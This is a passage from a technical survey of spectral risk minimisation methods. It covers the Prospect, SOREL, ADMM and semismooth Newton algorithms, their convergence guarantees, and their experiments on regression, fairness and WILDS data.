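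CVaR did better on the emotion data, where each tweet is assigned one of six emotions. Mehta and colleagues used half of the 16,000 training tweets to fine-tune BERT, a language model, with the ordinary average loss. They then froze BERT and trained a linear layer on the other half. Without the fine-tuning, training on the spectral objectives was unstable when the features did not separate the classes well. After fine-tuning, LSVRG needed to sort the losses only every 1,000 steps, and CVaR, the extremile and the ESRM all avoided ERM's very large test losses to a similar degree.

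## Prospect: spectral risk as protection against reweighted data

In the LSVRG paper, the shift cost ν mainly served to make the convergence proof work. A year later, Mehta, Roulet and colleagues from the same research group gave it a practical meaning in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2024). They describe training as a game against an opponent who changes the mix of the data and is penalized by ν per unit of change. They also present Prospect, an algorithm for training against this opponent.

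### The opponent's weights and their price

The designer chooses the parameters w. The opponent then looks at the n losses and picks weights q for the training examples from the permutahedron of the spectrum, so as to maximise

Σ qᵢℓᵢ(w) − ν·D(q).

The divergence D(q) is zero for uniform weights and grows as q moves away from them. The designer aims to minimise this maximum plus the usual penalty (μ/2)‖w‖². Training against the least favourable weighting in a stated set is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

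Mehta and colleagues use the χ² divergence in their experiments, which for uniform starting weights equals n‖q − 1/n‖². This is the previous section's squared penalty on a different scale, so a shift cost of ν here is equivalent to a shift cost of 2nν there. The table shows the opponent's best choice for the five losses of model A (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.5) under the extremile with r = 2.

| ν | Opponent's weights | Weighted loss | Price paid |
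|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 1.232 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 1.232 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.1325, 0.1425, 0.1625, 0.2025, 0.36 | 1.169 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.186, 0.188, 0.192, 0.200, 0.234 | 0.878 | 0.039 |

At ν = 0.1 the opponent still uses the full spectrum. At ν = 1 only the largest loss keeps its full weight, and at ν = 5 the limits of the permutahedron no longer matter. The opponent then gives example i the weight (1/n)(1 + (ℓᵢ − m)/(2ν)), where m is the average loss, and the objective becomes

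m + (variance of the losses)/(4ν).

For model A this is 0.8 + 0.78/20 = 0.839. The formula does not depend on the spectrum, so CVaR, the extremile and the ESRM all give the same objective when the penalty is high enough.

### Which shifts the objective covers

The opponent can only change how much each training example counts. Most accounts describe such shifts as changes in the proportions of subpopulations, such as patients from different hospitals. In slides for a talk on Prospect, Mehta (2023) treats each data point as its own subpopulation. The objective therefore covers any change in the proportions of groups, recorded or not, as long as the new weights stay inside the permutahedron.

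How far a group can grow depends on the spectrum. The table gives the limits for ν = 0 when relative proportions stay fixed among the examples in the group and among those outside it.

| Group's share of the training data | ESRM, ρ = 1 | Extremile, r = 2 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 41% | 51% | 60% | 100% |

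Up to these limits, and apart from sampling error, the average loss on the new mix cannot exceed the model's spectral risk on the training set. Mehta and colleagues used the first three spectra in their main experiments, but these give small groups little protection. If 1 per cent of the training patients have a rare disease, the guarantee holds only until about 2 per cent of new patients have it, so it would not help a specialist clinic.

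The objective does not cover new kinds of input, such as images from the new X-ray scanner. It can cover a change in the correct answer for a familiar input only if the old data includes examples with the new answer. Suppose a hospital used to readmit half of the patients of a certain type and now readmits none. The opponent can then move weight to the patients who were not readmitted. If the hospital used to readmit all of them, no weighting of the old records resembles the new policy.

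### Other sets of weightings

The opponent could be given a different set of weightings from the permutahedron. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) lists rank-based measures such as expected shortfall separately from worst cases over divergence balls. A divergence ball contains every weighting whose divergence from uniform is below a fixed radius. The table compares four opponents on the losses of model A.

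| What the opponent may do | Worst weights | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Extremile, r = 2, no price | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 1.232 |
| χ² ball of radius 0.32 | 0.110, 0.123, 0.149, 0.200, 0.418 | 1.300 |
| Any weights, KL price with ν = 1 | 0.061, 0.067, 0.082, 0.122, 0.668 | 1.293 |
| Any mix of two known groups | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1.300 |

The smallest χ² ball that contains the extremile's permutahedron has radius 0.32, and all the permutahedron's corners lie on its surface. As long as no weight becomes negative, the worst-case expected loss over a χ² ball is the mean loss plus the square root of the product of the radius and the variance of the losses.

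The third row uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the relative entropy from the section on CVaR, as a penalty and puts no other limit on the weights. The worst weights are then proportional to e^(ℓᵢ/ν), and the objective is ν times the logarithm of the average of e^(ℓᵢ/ν). Researchers call this exponential tilting. The exponential spectral risk has a similar name, but its weights grow with an example's rank, not with the size of its loss. If the largest loss of model A doubled to 5, its tilted weight would rise from 0.67 to 0.96, while its weight under any spectral risk without a penalty would stay the same. A spectral risk therefore limits the influence of one extreme example, although it still gives that example the largest weight.

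Group DRO, the fourth row, requires knowing which group each example belongs to. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), the groups are patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. The opponent chooses the proportions of the groups but cannot change the mix within a group, so the worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss. In the table, one group has the losses 0.1 and 2.5 and the other has the remaining three. The first group has the higher average, so the smallest loss, 0.1, gets a weight of 0.5, which cannot happen under a spectral risk. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies CVaR to known groups instead of examples, letting each group's weight grow by at most a factor of 1/α.

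### How Prospect runs

Unlike LSVRG, Prospect refreshes one example's loss at every step and recomputes the weights each time. For each example it stores the last computed loss lᵢ, the last computed gradient gᵢ (including the gradient of the penalty) and the weight ρᵢ that went with that gradient. It also keeps the opponent's current weights q for the stored losses, and the sum ḡ = Σ ρⱼgⱼ. After filling these tables at the starting point, it repeats the following steps:

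1. Draw one example i uniformly at random and compute its loss and gradient.
2. Form the direction v = nqᵢ(∇ℓᵢ(w) + μw) − nρᵢgᵢ + ḡ.
3. Move w by −ηv, where η is a constant step size.
4. Replace the stored loss of the example, and recompute q by sorting the stored losses and running the pool adjacent violators algorithm.
5. Replace the example's stored gradient and weight, and adjust ḡ to match.

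The proof uses a second random example in step 4, but Mehta and colleagues found that one example works about as well and used that version in their experiments.

The first term in step 2 is a biased estimate of the true gradient because q is the opponent's answer to the stored losses, some of which are out of date. As w settles, the stored losses approach the current ones. A positive ν makes q change gradually with the losses, so the bias disappears. The other two terms in step 2 reduce the noise, as they do in LSVRG, so the step size can stay constant.

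The example with the values 0, 1 and 5 shows the effect of refreshing single losses. At w = 2.4 the losses are 2.88, 0.98 and 3.38, so the value 5 has the largest weight. At w = 2.6 they are 3.38, 1.28 and 2.88, so the value 0 should have the largest weight. Suppose w has moved from 2.4 to 2.6 and Prospect has refreshed only the first loss. The table then contains 3.38, 0.98 and 3.38, and with a small positive ν the two tied examples each get a weight of 4/9. The weights have moved halfway to their new values, whereas LSVRG would keep the old weights until its next sort.

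Prospect has only one setting to tune, the step size η. LSVRG also requires choosing the number of steps between sorts. SaddleSAGA, the other main competitor, updates the opponent's weights with separate gradient steps, so it has two step sizes. Mehta and colleagues improved SaddleSAGA for their comparison by making the opponent's step size 10n times smaller than the designer's.

### Convergence, memory and computation

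Under the same assumptions on the losses as for LSVRG, with the same constants G and L, Prospect converges linearly for any positive ν if η is small enough. If ν is also at least of order G²/μ, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to

n + nσₙ(1 + L/μ),

which is the same rate as LSVRG's. On the poster for the paper, Mehta, Roulet and colleagues give the condition as ν ≥ 6G²/μ. The experiments use μ = 1/n, so for the concrete data and G = 1 this means a ν of at least 4,944, at which the objective is practically ERM. *Drago* (2024), which presents a later algorithm that Mehta helped to develop, also describes Prospect's rate as requiring a ν of at least order n. Prospect's theoretical advantage over LSVRG is therefore its guarantee for smaller ν, where the proof needs a much smaller step size and convergence may be much slower.

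The table of gradients can take a lot of memory because it has n × d entries for n examples and d parameters. For the iWildCam photographs (20,000 examples and 9,420 parameters), that is 188 million entries. In a linear model with one output, each gradient is the example's features multiplied by a single number, so storing only that number reduces the memory to order n + d. Neural networks don't allow this shortcut, so a table for 10 million parameters and 20,000 examples would take about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Mehta and colleagues trained only linear models in their experiments, sometimes on the outputs of a frozen network.

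Each step takes at most about n + d operations, compared with n × d for an exact gradient. Only one stored loss changes, so the algorithm can move it into place without re-sorting the whole table. But it still has to recompute the weights, which takes order n operations. Over one pass through the iWildCam data, recomputing the weights takes on the order of 400 million operations, more than the 188 million for updating the parameters. The paper's training curves count only losses and gradients, so they leave this work out.

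### When a small price changes nothing

A user who wants the plain spectral risk would set ν to zero, where the theorem no longer applies. Mehta and colleagues proved that a small positive ν can give exactly the same model. If all n losses differ at the optimum for ν = 0, that optimum stays the same for every ν up to some positive ν₀. With the χ² price, ν₀ has to satisfy

2nν₀(σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ) < ℓ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − ℓ₍ᵢ₎

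for each pair of neighbouring losses at the optimum. The opponent then still prefers the full spectrum, so the gradient there is zero with or without the price.

This ν₀ can be very small. Suppose 800 losses lie at random between 0 and 1. For the extremile with r = 2, ν₀ depends on the gap between the closest pair of losses, which is typically about 1/800². For CVaR at α = 0.5, only the gap at the cut-off matters. It is typically about 1/800, but the weight jumps by 0.0025 there. ν₀ is about 0.0003 in both cases. Nobody knows the gaps before training, so in practice the result supports trying a very small ν but doesn't provide a way to choose its value.

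### Training curves

The main experiments used the CVaR, extremile and ESRM spectra from the LSVRG paper, all with ν = 1. For regression, Mehta and colleagues reused the yacht, energy and concrete data from the LSVRG experiments and added two larger datasets, on the movement of a robot arm (6,553 training examples) and the output of a power plant (7,654). SGD and SRDA again failed to reach the optimum at any learning rate. Prospect converged linearly, at least as fast as LSVRG and SaddleSAGA and often faster. It reached a suboptimality gap of 10⁻⁸ in half as many passes as LSVRG for CVaR on the concrete data and for the extremile on the power-plant data. For the ESRM on the yacht data, Prospect needed 40 passes to reach a precision that took SaddleSAGA 64.

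In the preprint, Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with more extreme spectra, weaker parameter penalties and shift costs of 0.001 and zero. Prospect remained the best method or close to it. Even at a shift cost of zero, all three variance-reduced methods appeared to converge linearly, whereas LSVRG had converged only sublinearly for CVaR in the earlier paper.

The results at ν = 1 are good evidence about the algorithms but weaker evidence about spectral risk. In the previous section's units, ν = 1 is a smoothing of 2n, about 2,000 times that in the LSVRG experiments. Suppose a trained model's losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. The opponent's best weights then typically lie inside the permutahedra of both CVaR and the extremile, so both objectives equal the mean plus a quarter of the variance, which is 0.21. Without smoothing, the CVaR objective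 would be 0.34 and the extremile objective 0.30. On data sets with small losses, the different spectra may therefore have given nearly the same objective, close to that of ERM.

### The argument from reweighting to fairness

A demographic group is one of the subpopulations whose weight the opponent can raise. According to *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), Robert Williamson and Aditya Menon proposed CVaR as a notion of fairness in *Fairness Risk Measures* (2019) because it can be seen as the worst average loss over subgroups of a given size. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) adds that a designer can use measures such as CVaR to make performance more consistent even without knowing anyone's sensitive characteristics.

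By this argument, a CVaR close to the mean limits the gap between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have an overall average loss of 0.5 and a CVaR of 0.6 at α = 0.5. Neither group's average can exceed 0.6, so neither can be below 0.4, and the gap is at most 0.2. But CVaR can also be high when the groups are treated equally. If the model has a loss of 1 on 30 per cent of each group and 0 on everyone else, both groups average 0.3, while CVaR is 0.6. Lowering CVaR then means reducing the differences between individuals, which may not make the groups any more equal.

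When the data records group membership, a designer can target the groups directly. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) calculates a risk for each component of the classification error and then combines these risks, for example by mixing their mean with their CVaR. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies CVaR to the fairness gaps of many groups, which gives a more lenient test than using only the largest gap.

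### Hospital readmission and income

Mehta and colleagues tested the link to fairness on two data sets, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. One task used ten years of records from 130 US hospitals to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. The other used census survey data to predict the incomes of US adults. The models did not receive the protected attribute, which was gender for the patients and race for the income data.

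The measure was the statistical parity score, which is zero when a model's predictions have the same distribution in every group. For readmission, Mehta's slides describe it as the difference between the predicted rates for men and women. Statistical parity is a different goal from Williamson and Menon's because it compares predictions and ignores losses. A model that predicts the same outcome for everyone has perfect parity, however many errors it makes. If men and women are readmitted at different rates, even a model that is always right violates parity.

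On the readmission data with the CVaR objective, the score averaged 0.82 per cent for Prospect and 1.38 per cent for LSVRG over the last ten passes. Mehta and colleagues call this a 40 per cent relative improvement. Prospect's score was also stable, while LSVRG's had a standard deviation of 0.25 points and its training did not converge. However, the standard deviation measures variation between passes, not the uncertainty from a small test set. With about 500 men and 500 women, changing one patient's prediction moves the score by 0.2 points, so the gap between the two methods is equivalent to about three patients' predictions.

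On the income data, a lower value of the spectral objective did not guarantee a better parity score. Prospect's score improved as its objective fell, which seems to support the link between robustness and fairness, while SaddleSAGA failed to converge and its score did not improve. But SGD scored better than Prospect despite optimising the objective less well, with a suboptimality gap under CVaR that never fell below about 0.1. One possible reason is that SGD's predictions varied less from person to person, which can bring the groups' distributions closer together without making the errors more equal. Mehta and colleagues did not test this.

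### Product reviews and wildlife photographs

Two further tasks come from WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data differ from the training data. In the Amazon task, a model predicts a product review's star rating from its text. As with the emotion data, Mehta and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fine-tuned BERT, here on 10,000 examples. They grouped the 10,000 test reviews by true rating and reported the error rate in the worst of the five groups. No reviewer appears in both the training and test data, so the shift is not purely a reweighting.

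With the extremile, the worst-group error was 77.38 per cent for Prospect and 77.53 per cent for SaddleSAGA. In a group of 500 reviews, this difference would be less than one review. SaddleSAGA's error varied by 1.57 points between passes, so Prospect's main advantage was again stability. Neither method did much better than guessing one of the five ratings at random, which would give an error of 80 per cent in every group.

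Because iWildCam has 60 classes, Mehta and colleagues used the median error across them. Prospect and LSVRG were almost one point better than SaddleSAGA, although SaddleSAGA had minimised the training objective further than LSVRG, so better optimisation again did not mean better test results. The median is an odd measure for an objective that targets large losses, because it would not change if the worst classes got worse.

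All of these comparisons are between optimisers of the same objective. Testing whether the objective itself helps would require comparing its parity and group errors with those of an ERM model, but the preprint and its appendices don't report these errors for ERM. The closest evidence is the LSVRG paper's iWildCam comparison, where the extremile and the ESRM did better than ERM, but it used no smoothing and did not measure errors by class. An ERM baseline would have been easy to add, because Prospect with equal weights is SAGA, a standard algorithm for ERM.

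## SOREL and splitting methods: minimising the spectral risk without smoothing

LSVRG and Prospect have convergence guarantees only for a smoothed objective. Mehta and colleagues showed that a very small shift cost does not move the optimum, but only if no two losses are equal there. *SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2025) presents a stochastic algorithm that converges to the minimum of the spectral risk itself, with or without such ties. Jiang also helped develop two other methods that reach the same minimum by using the whole training set at every step.

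### Ties at the optimum

Suppose a model has one parameter w and two training examples with losses ℓ₁ = (w − 1)² and ℓ₂ = (w + 1)², and the spectrum puts all the weight on the larger loss. The spectral risk is then (|w| + 1)². Its minimum is 1, at w = 0, where the two losses are equal.

One way to minimise the risk is to give the larger loss all the weight, minimise the weighted sum, and repeat. At w = 1 the second loss is larger, and minimising it gives w = −1. There the first loss is larger, and minimising it gives w = 1. The algorithm alternates between these two points forever, and the risk at both is 4. Ge and Jiang use this example, with both losses halved, to explain why they limit how much the weights can change.

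If the weights are q₁ and q₂, the weighted sum has its minimum at w = q₁ − q₂. The algorithm therefore finds the optimum only with weights of one half each, which it never tries. Damping fixes this. Instead of the weights that maximise q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂, the algorithm chooses those that maximise

q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂ − (1/(2η))‖q − q_old‖²,

where q_old is the previous pair of weights and η sets how far they can move. The table compares the two procedures for η = 0.1. Both start at w = 1 with all the weight on the first loss.

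| Round | Exact weights | w | Risk | Damped weights | w | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.22 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.28 |

Each damped round multiplies w by 1 − 4η, which is 0.6 here. If η is 0.5 or more, the damping is too weak and w keeps oscillating.

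Smoothing pulls the weights towards uniform throughout training, so it moves the optimum. Damping instead pulls them towards their previous values, and this pull vanishes once the weights stop changing. In the earlier example with the values 0, 1 and 5, smoothing strong enough to stop the jumps moved the solution from 2.5 to 2.21. With enough damping, w settles at exactly 2.5, with weights of about 0.41, 0.11 and 0.48 on the three values.

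Ties at the optimum are common when the weights rise steeply. Training lowers the largest losses until they equal other losses, after which reducing one loss raises another. With a single parameter, the slope of the objective increases gradually between ties and jumps at each tie. The minimum is where the slope changes from negative to positive, which can happen at a jump. In the three-value example, the slope is −0.39 just below w = 2.5 and 0.72 just above. The size of a jump is the difference between the two examples' weights times the difference between their gradients. The mean has no jumps because its weights are equal, while CVaR has large ones at the cut-off.

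In the extreme case, where the risk is the maximum loss, a straight line fitted to three or more points with no penalty on the parameters always leaves at least three points tied for the largest error. Ge and Jiang also found the problem in real data. They reduced the yacht data to two features and trained a linear model on them. The parameters oscillated near points where losses tied, but reached the optimum when damping was added.

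### How SOREL runs

SOREL is short for "stochastic optimizer for spectral risks minimization with trajectory stabilization". It starts from the maximum form of the spectral risk and looks for

the minimum over w of the maximum over q of Σ qᵢℓᵢ(w) + g(w),

where q ranges over the permutahedron and g is a penalty on the parameters. It improves q and w in turn, with damping on both. Each round has three steps:

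1. Compute all n losses at the current parameters and extrapolate them. If the last round changed a loss by some amount, add a fraction θ of that change to its current value.
2. Choose the weights that maximise the weighted sum of the extrapolated losses minus (1/(2η))‖q − q_old‖².
3. Keep these weights fixed and take LSVRG's corrected steps on Σ qᵢℓᵢ(w) + g(w) + (1/(2τ))‖w − w_old‖², where w_old is the parameter vector at the start of the round.

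Step 2 adds η times the losses to the old weights and projects the result onto the permutahedron. Sorting followed by the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this projection in about n log n operations. SOREL recomputes the weights once per round, whereas Prospect does so after every gradient.

The extrapolation in step 1 compensates for a delay, because each weight update uses losses that the next model update will change. In the two-loss example, the first damped round moves w from 1 to 0.6 and reduces the difference between the losses from 4 to 2.4. SOREL uses θ = 1/2 in the second round, which gives an extrapolated difference of 1.6. Updating the weights with that figure and then fully optimising the model gives an actual difference of 1.76, so the extrapolated losses predict the next round better than the current ones do.

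During training, η grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the weights are damped less, while τ shrinks, so the parameters are damped more and stay closer to their last values. The convergence proof requires τ to shrink. θ grows from 0 towards 1.

In practice, Ge and Jiang take n corrected steps per round. They tune only the learning rate and a constant C, with η = C(k + 1)/n in round k, counting from zero. The theorem requires C = μ/(8G²), where μ measures the strength of the penalty and G bounds the length of the gradients. Their experiments use μ = 1/n, so if G = 1, C should be 0.00015 for the concrete data. The smallest value they tried on the regression tasks was 0.01, about 66 times larger, so the practical algorithm damps the weights much less than the theorem requires.

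### The rate and its conditions

The theorem assumes convex losses with bounded gradients that change at a bounded rate L. It also requires the penalty g to be strongly convex, meaning that g minus (μ/2)‖w‖² is still convex for some positive μ. The usual squared penalty satisfies this condition. The ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the parameters and sets many of them to zero, does not. Under these assumptions, the expected squared distance to the optimum after K rounds is of order

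nG²/(μ²K²).

Reducing the squared distance to ε therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/√ε. The total number of gradients is of order n^(3/2)G/(μ√ε), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that depends on L/μ.

This nearly matches a lower bound from Ouyang and Xu (2021), who proved that deterministic gradient-based methods need at least on the order of 1/√ε steps for a broad class of min-max problems. "Near-optimal" refers to the dependence on ε, not to the factors n^(3/2) and 1/μ. The rate is slower than linear convergence. To get ten times closer to the optimum, SOREL needs about ten times as many rounds, while a linearly convergent method needs only a fixed number of additional steps.

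The comparison with linear convergence is not quite fair, however, because LSVRG and Prospect converge linearly to a different point. Approaching the true optimum with a smoothed method means reducing ν along with ε, and each reduction slows the method down. By Ge and Jiang's estimate, Prospect's guarantee then requires a number of gradients proportional to at least 1/ε². Getting ten times closer would take 10,000 times as many.

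Ge and Jiang call SOREL the first stochastic algorithm with a convergence guarantee for spectral risk minimisation. That claim needs some qualification, because Ordered SGD converges for the particular spectra that its batches produce, AdaCVaR has a guarantee for CVaR, and general stochastic methods for min-max problems also apply, at the slower rate of 1/ε. *Drago*, the later algorithm that Mehta helped develop, has the same dependence on n and ε as SOREL with ν set to ε and a batch size of one. Ge and Jiang make this comparison themselves, having learned of *Drago* after submitting their paper.

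The guarantee is weak for the data sets in the experiments. With μ = 1/n and G = 1, the bound is of order n³/K². For the 824 examples in the concrete data set, it falls below 1 only after about 24,000 rounds, while the training curves cover about 100 passes. As with LSVRG, the algorithm works much better in the experiments than its theorem guarantees.

### Five regression tasks

Ge and Jiang compared SOREL with SGD, LSVRG and Prospect on the five regression data sets from the Prospect paper: yacht, energy, concrete, robot arm and power plant. They trained linear models with the squared loss on CVaR at α = 0.5, the ESRM with ρ = 2 and the extremile with r = 2.5. They set ν to zero for LSVRG and Prospect, so all the methods had the same target.

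In most cases, SOREL came closest to the optimum for a given number of passes or a given running time, and it roughly matched the other methods on the robot-arm data. On the power-plant data, Prospect needed fewer passes, but SOREL took much less time because it recomputes the weights far less often. SGD again failed to converge.

SOREL reached the optimum in every setting, but LSVRG and Prospect often stopped short of it. The same happened when Ge and Jiang used batches of 64 for all the methods, which made each of them faster. These results seem to contradict those of Mehta and colleagues, who found earlier that LSVRG without smoothing converged linearly for the extremile and the ESRM, and that Prospect appeared to do so for every spectrum they tried at ν = 0.

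Ties can explain both findings. Suppose an algorithm recomputes the exact weights at every step of the two-loss example and follows the gradient from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001. The objective falls steadily for about 350 steps. Then w crosses zero and eventually bounces between about 0.001 and −0.001, where the objective is 0.002 above its minimum. Halving the learning rate halves this remaining error but doubles the training time. The algorithm therefore makes good progress until it gets close to the tie, and a plot that ends before then doesn't show the problem. If no losses tie at the optimum, the ranking settles and progress can continue.

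This floor depends on the learning rate and on how much the tied examples' weights differ. Ge and Jiang used a steeper ESRM and a steeper extremile than those in the earlier papers' main experiments, which raises the floor. For CVaR at α = 0.5, where the weights differ most, LSVRG converged only sublinearly in its own paper. Ge and Jiang did not report how many losses tied at the optimum, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

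An inaccurate reference value is a less likely cause of the gap for LSVRG and Prospect. Ge and Jiang computed the optimum with L-BFGS, a standard method for smooth functions. In some runs SOREL found a lower objective, which means the reference was slightly too high. But this error makes every method look closer to the optimum than it is, so it cannot create the gap.

A further test compared the four methods on small neural networks with one hidden layer, for which none of them has a guarantee. SOREL had the lowest final objective in all six combinations of data set and spectrum. For CVaR on the energy data it reached 0.048, compared with 0.055 for SGD, 0.067 for Prospect and 0.070 for LSVRG. Its lead on the concrete data was small, at 0.089 to Prospect's 0.091. SGD beat both LSVRG and Prospect on the energy data under all three spectra, so a biased objective may matter less for networks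 than how a method searches.

### Fairness scores with ERM as a baseline

The fairness experiments with Prospect did not compare the spectral objectives with ERM. Ge and Jiang made this comparison on two data sets with race as the protected attribute. The first task was to predict whether adults in California were employed. Its score is the difference between the share of employed Black people and the share of employed White people whom the model correctly classifies as employed. The second task was to predict law students' grades, and its score adds up how far each racial group's average prediction lies from the overall average. The table gives the scores of the models trained with SOREL.

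| Objective | Employment | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0209 | 0.0519 |
| CVaR | 0.0055 | 0.0389 |
| ESRM | 0.0177 | 0.0412 |
| Extremile | 0.0013 | 0.0438 |

All three spectral objectives improved both scores, but the effect on the grades is more reliable. The employment score is a signed difference averaged over five splits of the data, so gaps that favour different groups in different splits can cancel out. The employment gap was also only two percentage points to begin with.

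Using a better optimiser mattered less than changing the objective. For CVaR on the grades, LSVRG's suboptimality gap was about 200 times SOREL's, but its fairness score was 0.0390, almost the same as SOREL's. But poor optimisation could hurt. On the employment task, SGD on the ESRM scored 0.0247, worse than ERM. When Ge and Jiang tested the California models in four other states, those trained on CVaR often had both higher accuracy and better fairness scores than those trained with ERM.

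### ADMM: separating the ranking from the model

Unlike the stochastic methods, the algorithm in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2023) processes all the examples at every step, which lets it handle the ranking exactly. It applies the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into two easier ones and makes their solutions agree.

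For a linear classifier with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, the loss on example i depends only on the score zᵢ = −yᵢ(xᵢ·w), where xᵢ contains the example's features. A positive score means that the classifier is wrong. In matrix form, z = Dw. Xiao and colleagues treat z as a separate variable and minimise

Σ σᵢ l(z₍ᵢ₎) + g(w), subject to z = Dw,

where l is the individual loss. The first term contains the ranking but no model parameters, and the second contains the parameters but no ranking. Each round has three steps:

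1. Update the scores z, balancing the spectral risk against the squared distance to a target. The target is Dw plus a correction for past disagreement.
2. Update the parameters w so that Dw fits the new scores, taking the penalty g into account. With a squared penalty this is a least-squares problem that has an exact formula. With an ℓ1 penalty it is a lasso problem, for which fast solvers exist.
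3. Update the correction by the remaining difference between z and Dw.

The ranking makes step 1 look difficult, but the order of the solution is known in advance. The loss l increases with the score, so sorting the losses is the same as sorting the scores. If two scores were in a different order from their targets, swapping them would leave the spectral risk unchanged and bring both closer to their targets overall. The algorithm can therefore sort the targets m once and solve an ordered subproblem, which is to minimise

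Σ [σᵢ l(zᵢ) + (β/2)(zᵢ − mᵢ)²], subject to z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ,

where β is the strength of the pull towards the targets. Pooling adjacent violators solves it.

Suppose two examples have targets of 1.0 and 1.4, with the hinge loss max(0, 1 + z), β = 1 and all the weight on the larger loss. Updating the scores separately would leave the first at 1.0 and lower the second to 0.4, reversing their order. The algorithm pools the examples and finds their best common score, 0.7. Both losses are then 1.7, so the step lands exactly on the tie instead of jumping back and forth across it.

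The approach requires a linear model and a convex individual loss that increases with the score, such as the logistic, hinge or exponential loss. This excludes the squared loss, and therefore the five regression tasks above. If the penalty's gradient changes at a bounded rate, as the squared penalty's does, the number of rounds needed to satisfy the optimality conditions to within ε grows at most as 1/ε². For an ℓ1 penalty, the same guarantee requires an assumption about how the correction behaves during training. Smoothing the penalty relaxes this assumption, but the algorithm then needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. The framework also covers rank-based losses with decreasing weights, although for these losses a point can satisfy the optimality conditions without being the minimum.

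Xiao and colleagues tested CVaR at α = 0.2 on two classification data sets. With the logistic loss and a squared penalty, ADMM and LSVRG reached the same objective, 0.6522, on a set with four features. ADMM reached a lower objective than the other methods on the second set, where the task was to recognise internet advertisements from 1,558 features. With the hinge loss and an ℓ1 penalty, its objective there was 0.135, compared with 0.140 for SGD and about 0.145 for LSVRG, but its test accuracy was 95.9 per cent, about half a percentage point below theirs.

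ADMM has no learning rate to tune, whereas a stochastic method with a poorly chosen one can end far from the minimum. On the four-feature data with the hinge loss and an ℓ1 penalty, one version of LSVRG ended at 0.912 and SGD at 0.857, while the minimum was about 0.679. ADMM still requires the user to choose how β grows, and Xiao and colleagues used a different schedule for each type of objective.

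Xiao and colleagues plotted the running times for spectral risks but did not tabulate them. ADMM generally got close to the minimum faster than SGD and LSVRG, but the stochastic methods made better early progress on larger samples. The exact times reported are for a non-convex rank-based loss that leads to the same ordered subproblem. With 1,000 simulated examples and the logistic loss, ADMM took 11 seconds and the two versions of LSVRG took 95 and 110. With 10,000 examples and twice as many features, ADMM took 222 seconds and the LSVRG versions took 206 and 222, so ADMM was no longer faster. Pooling can take on the order of n² comparisons in the worst case, although CVaR needs only on the order of n, and Xiao and colleagues name large samples as a limitation.

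### A Newton method for sparse models

*A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization* (2026) is designed for data with far more features than examples, such as measurements of gene activity in tumours. The method uses an ℓ1 penalty to select a few useful features. SOREL's theorem does not cover this problem because the ℓ1 penalty is not strongly convex.

The method uses the same splitting, with scores z = Dw + c for a fixed offset c, but solves the dual problem, which has one unknown per training example instead of one per feature. In one experiment, this meant 76 unknowns instead of 36,547. The method solves a sequence of subproblems in these unknowns, each with a quadratic term that penalises constraint violations, which is why its name includes "augmented Lagrangian".

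Computing the gradient of each subproblem requires solving an ordered problem like the one in ADMM. An improved pooling procedure does this with at most 2n − 1 one-dimensional minimisations, or at most n + 1 for CVaR when αn is a whole number. Newton's method also needs the derivative of the gradient, which doesn't exist where examples join or leave a tied group or where a parameter becomes zero. A semismooth Newton method uses a generalised derivative at these points, and its convergence still speeds up as it nears the subproblem's solution.

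Sparsity reduces the computation in these Newton steps because only the q currently selected features enter the linear system. Building the system takes on the order of n²q operations, instead of n²d with all d features. The part of the system that comes from the ranking has a simple block structure, so applying its inverse takes only on the order of n operations.

The individual loss must be convex, never decrease with the score, and be either the hinge loss or a loss with a sufficiently regular derivative, such as the logistic loss. The full algorithm converges to an optimum, at a linear rate once it is close, if the distance to the set of solutions is at most proportional to the violation of the optimality conditions. This condition holds for the hinge loss and a smoothed version of it, but must be assumed for the logistic loss.

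The experiments compared the method with ADMM on a text data set (Dexter) and two sets of gene measurements, one for liver cancer and one for breast cancer. The table gives running times in seconds for CVaR at α = 0.15, with the middle of three penalty strengths.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Loss | Newton method | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter | 300 | 20,000 | Logistic | 3.4 | 19.8 |
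| Dexter | 300 | 20,000 | Hinge | 3.1 | 207.8 |
| Liver | 76 | 36,547 | Logistic | 2.6 | 52.0 |
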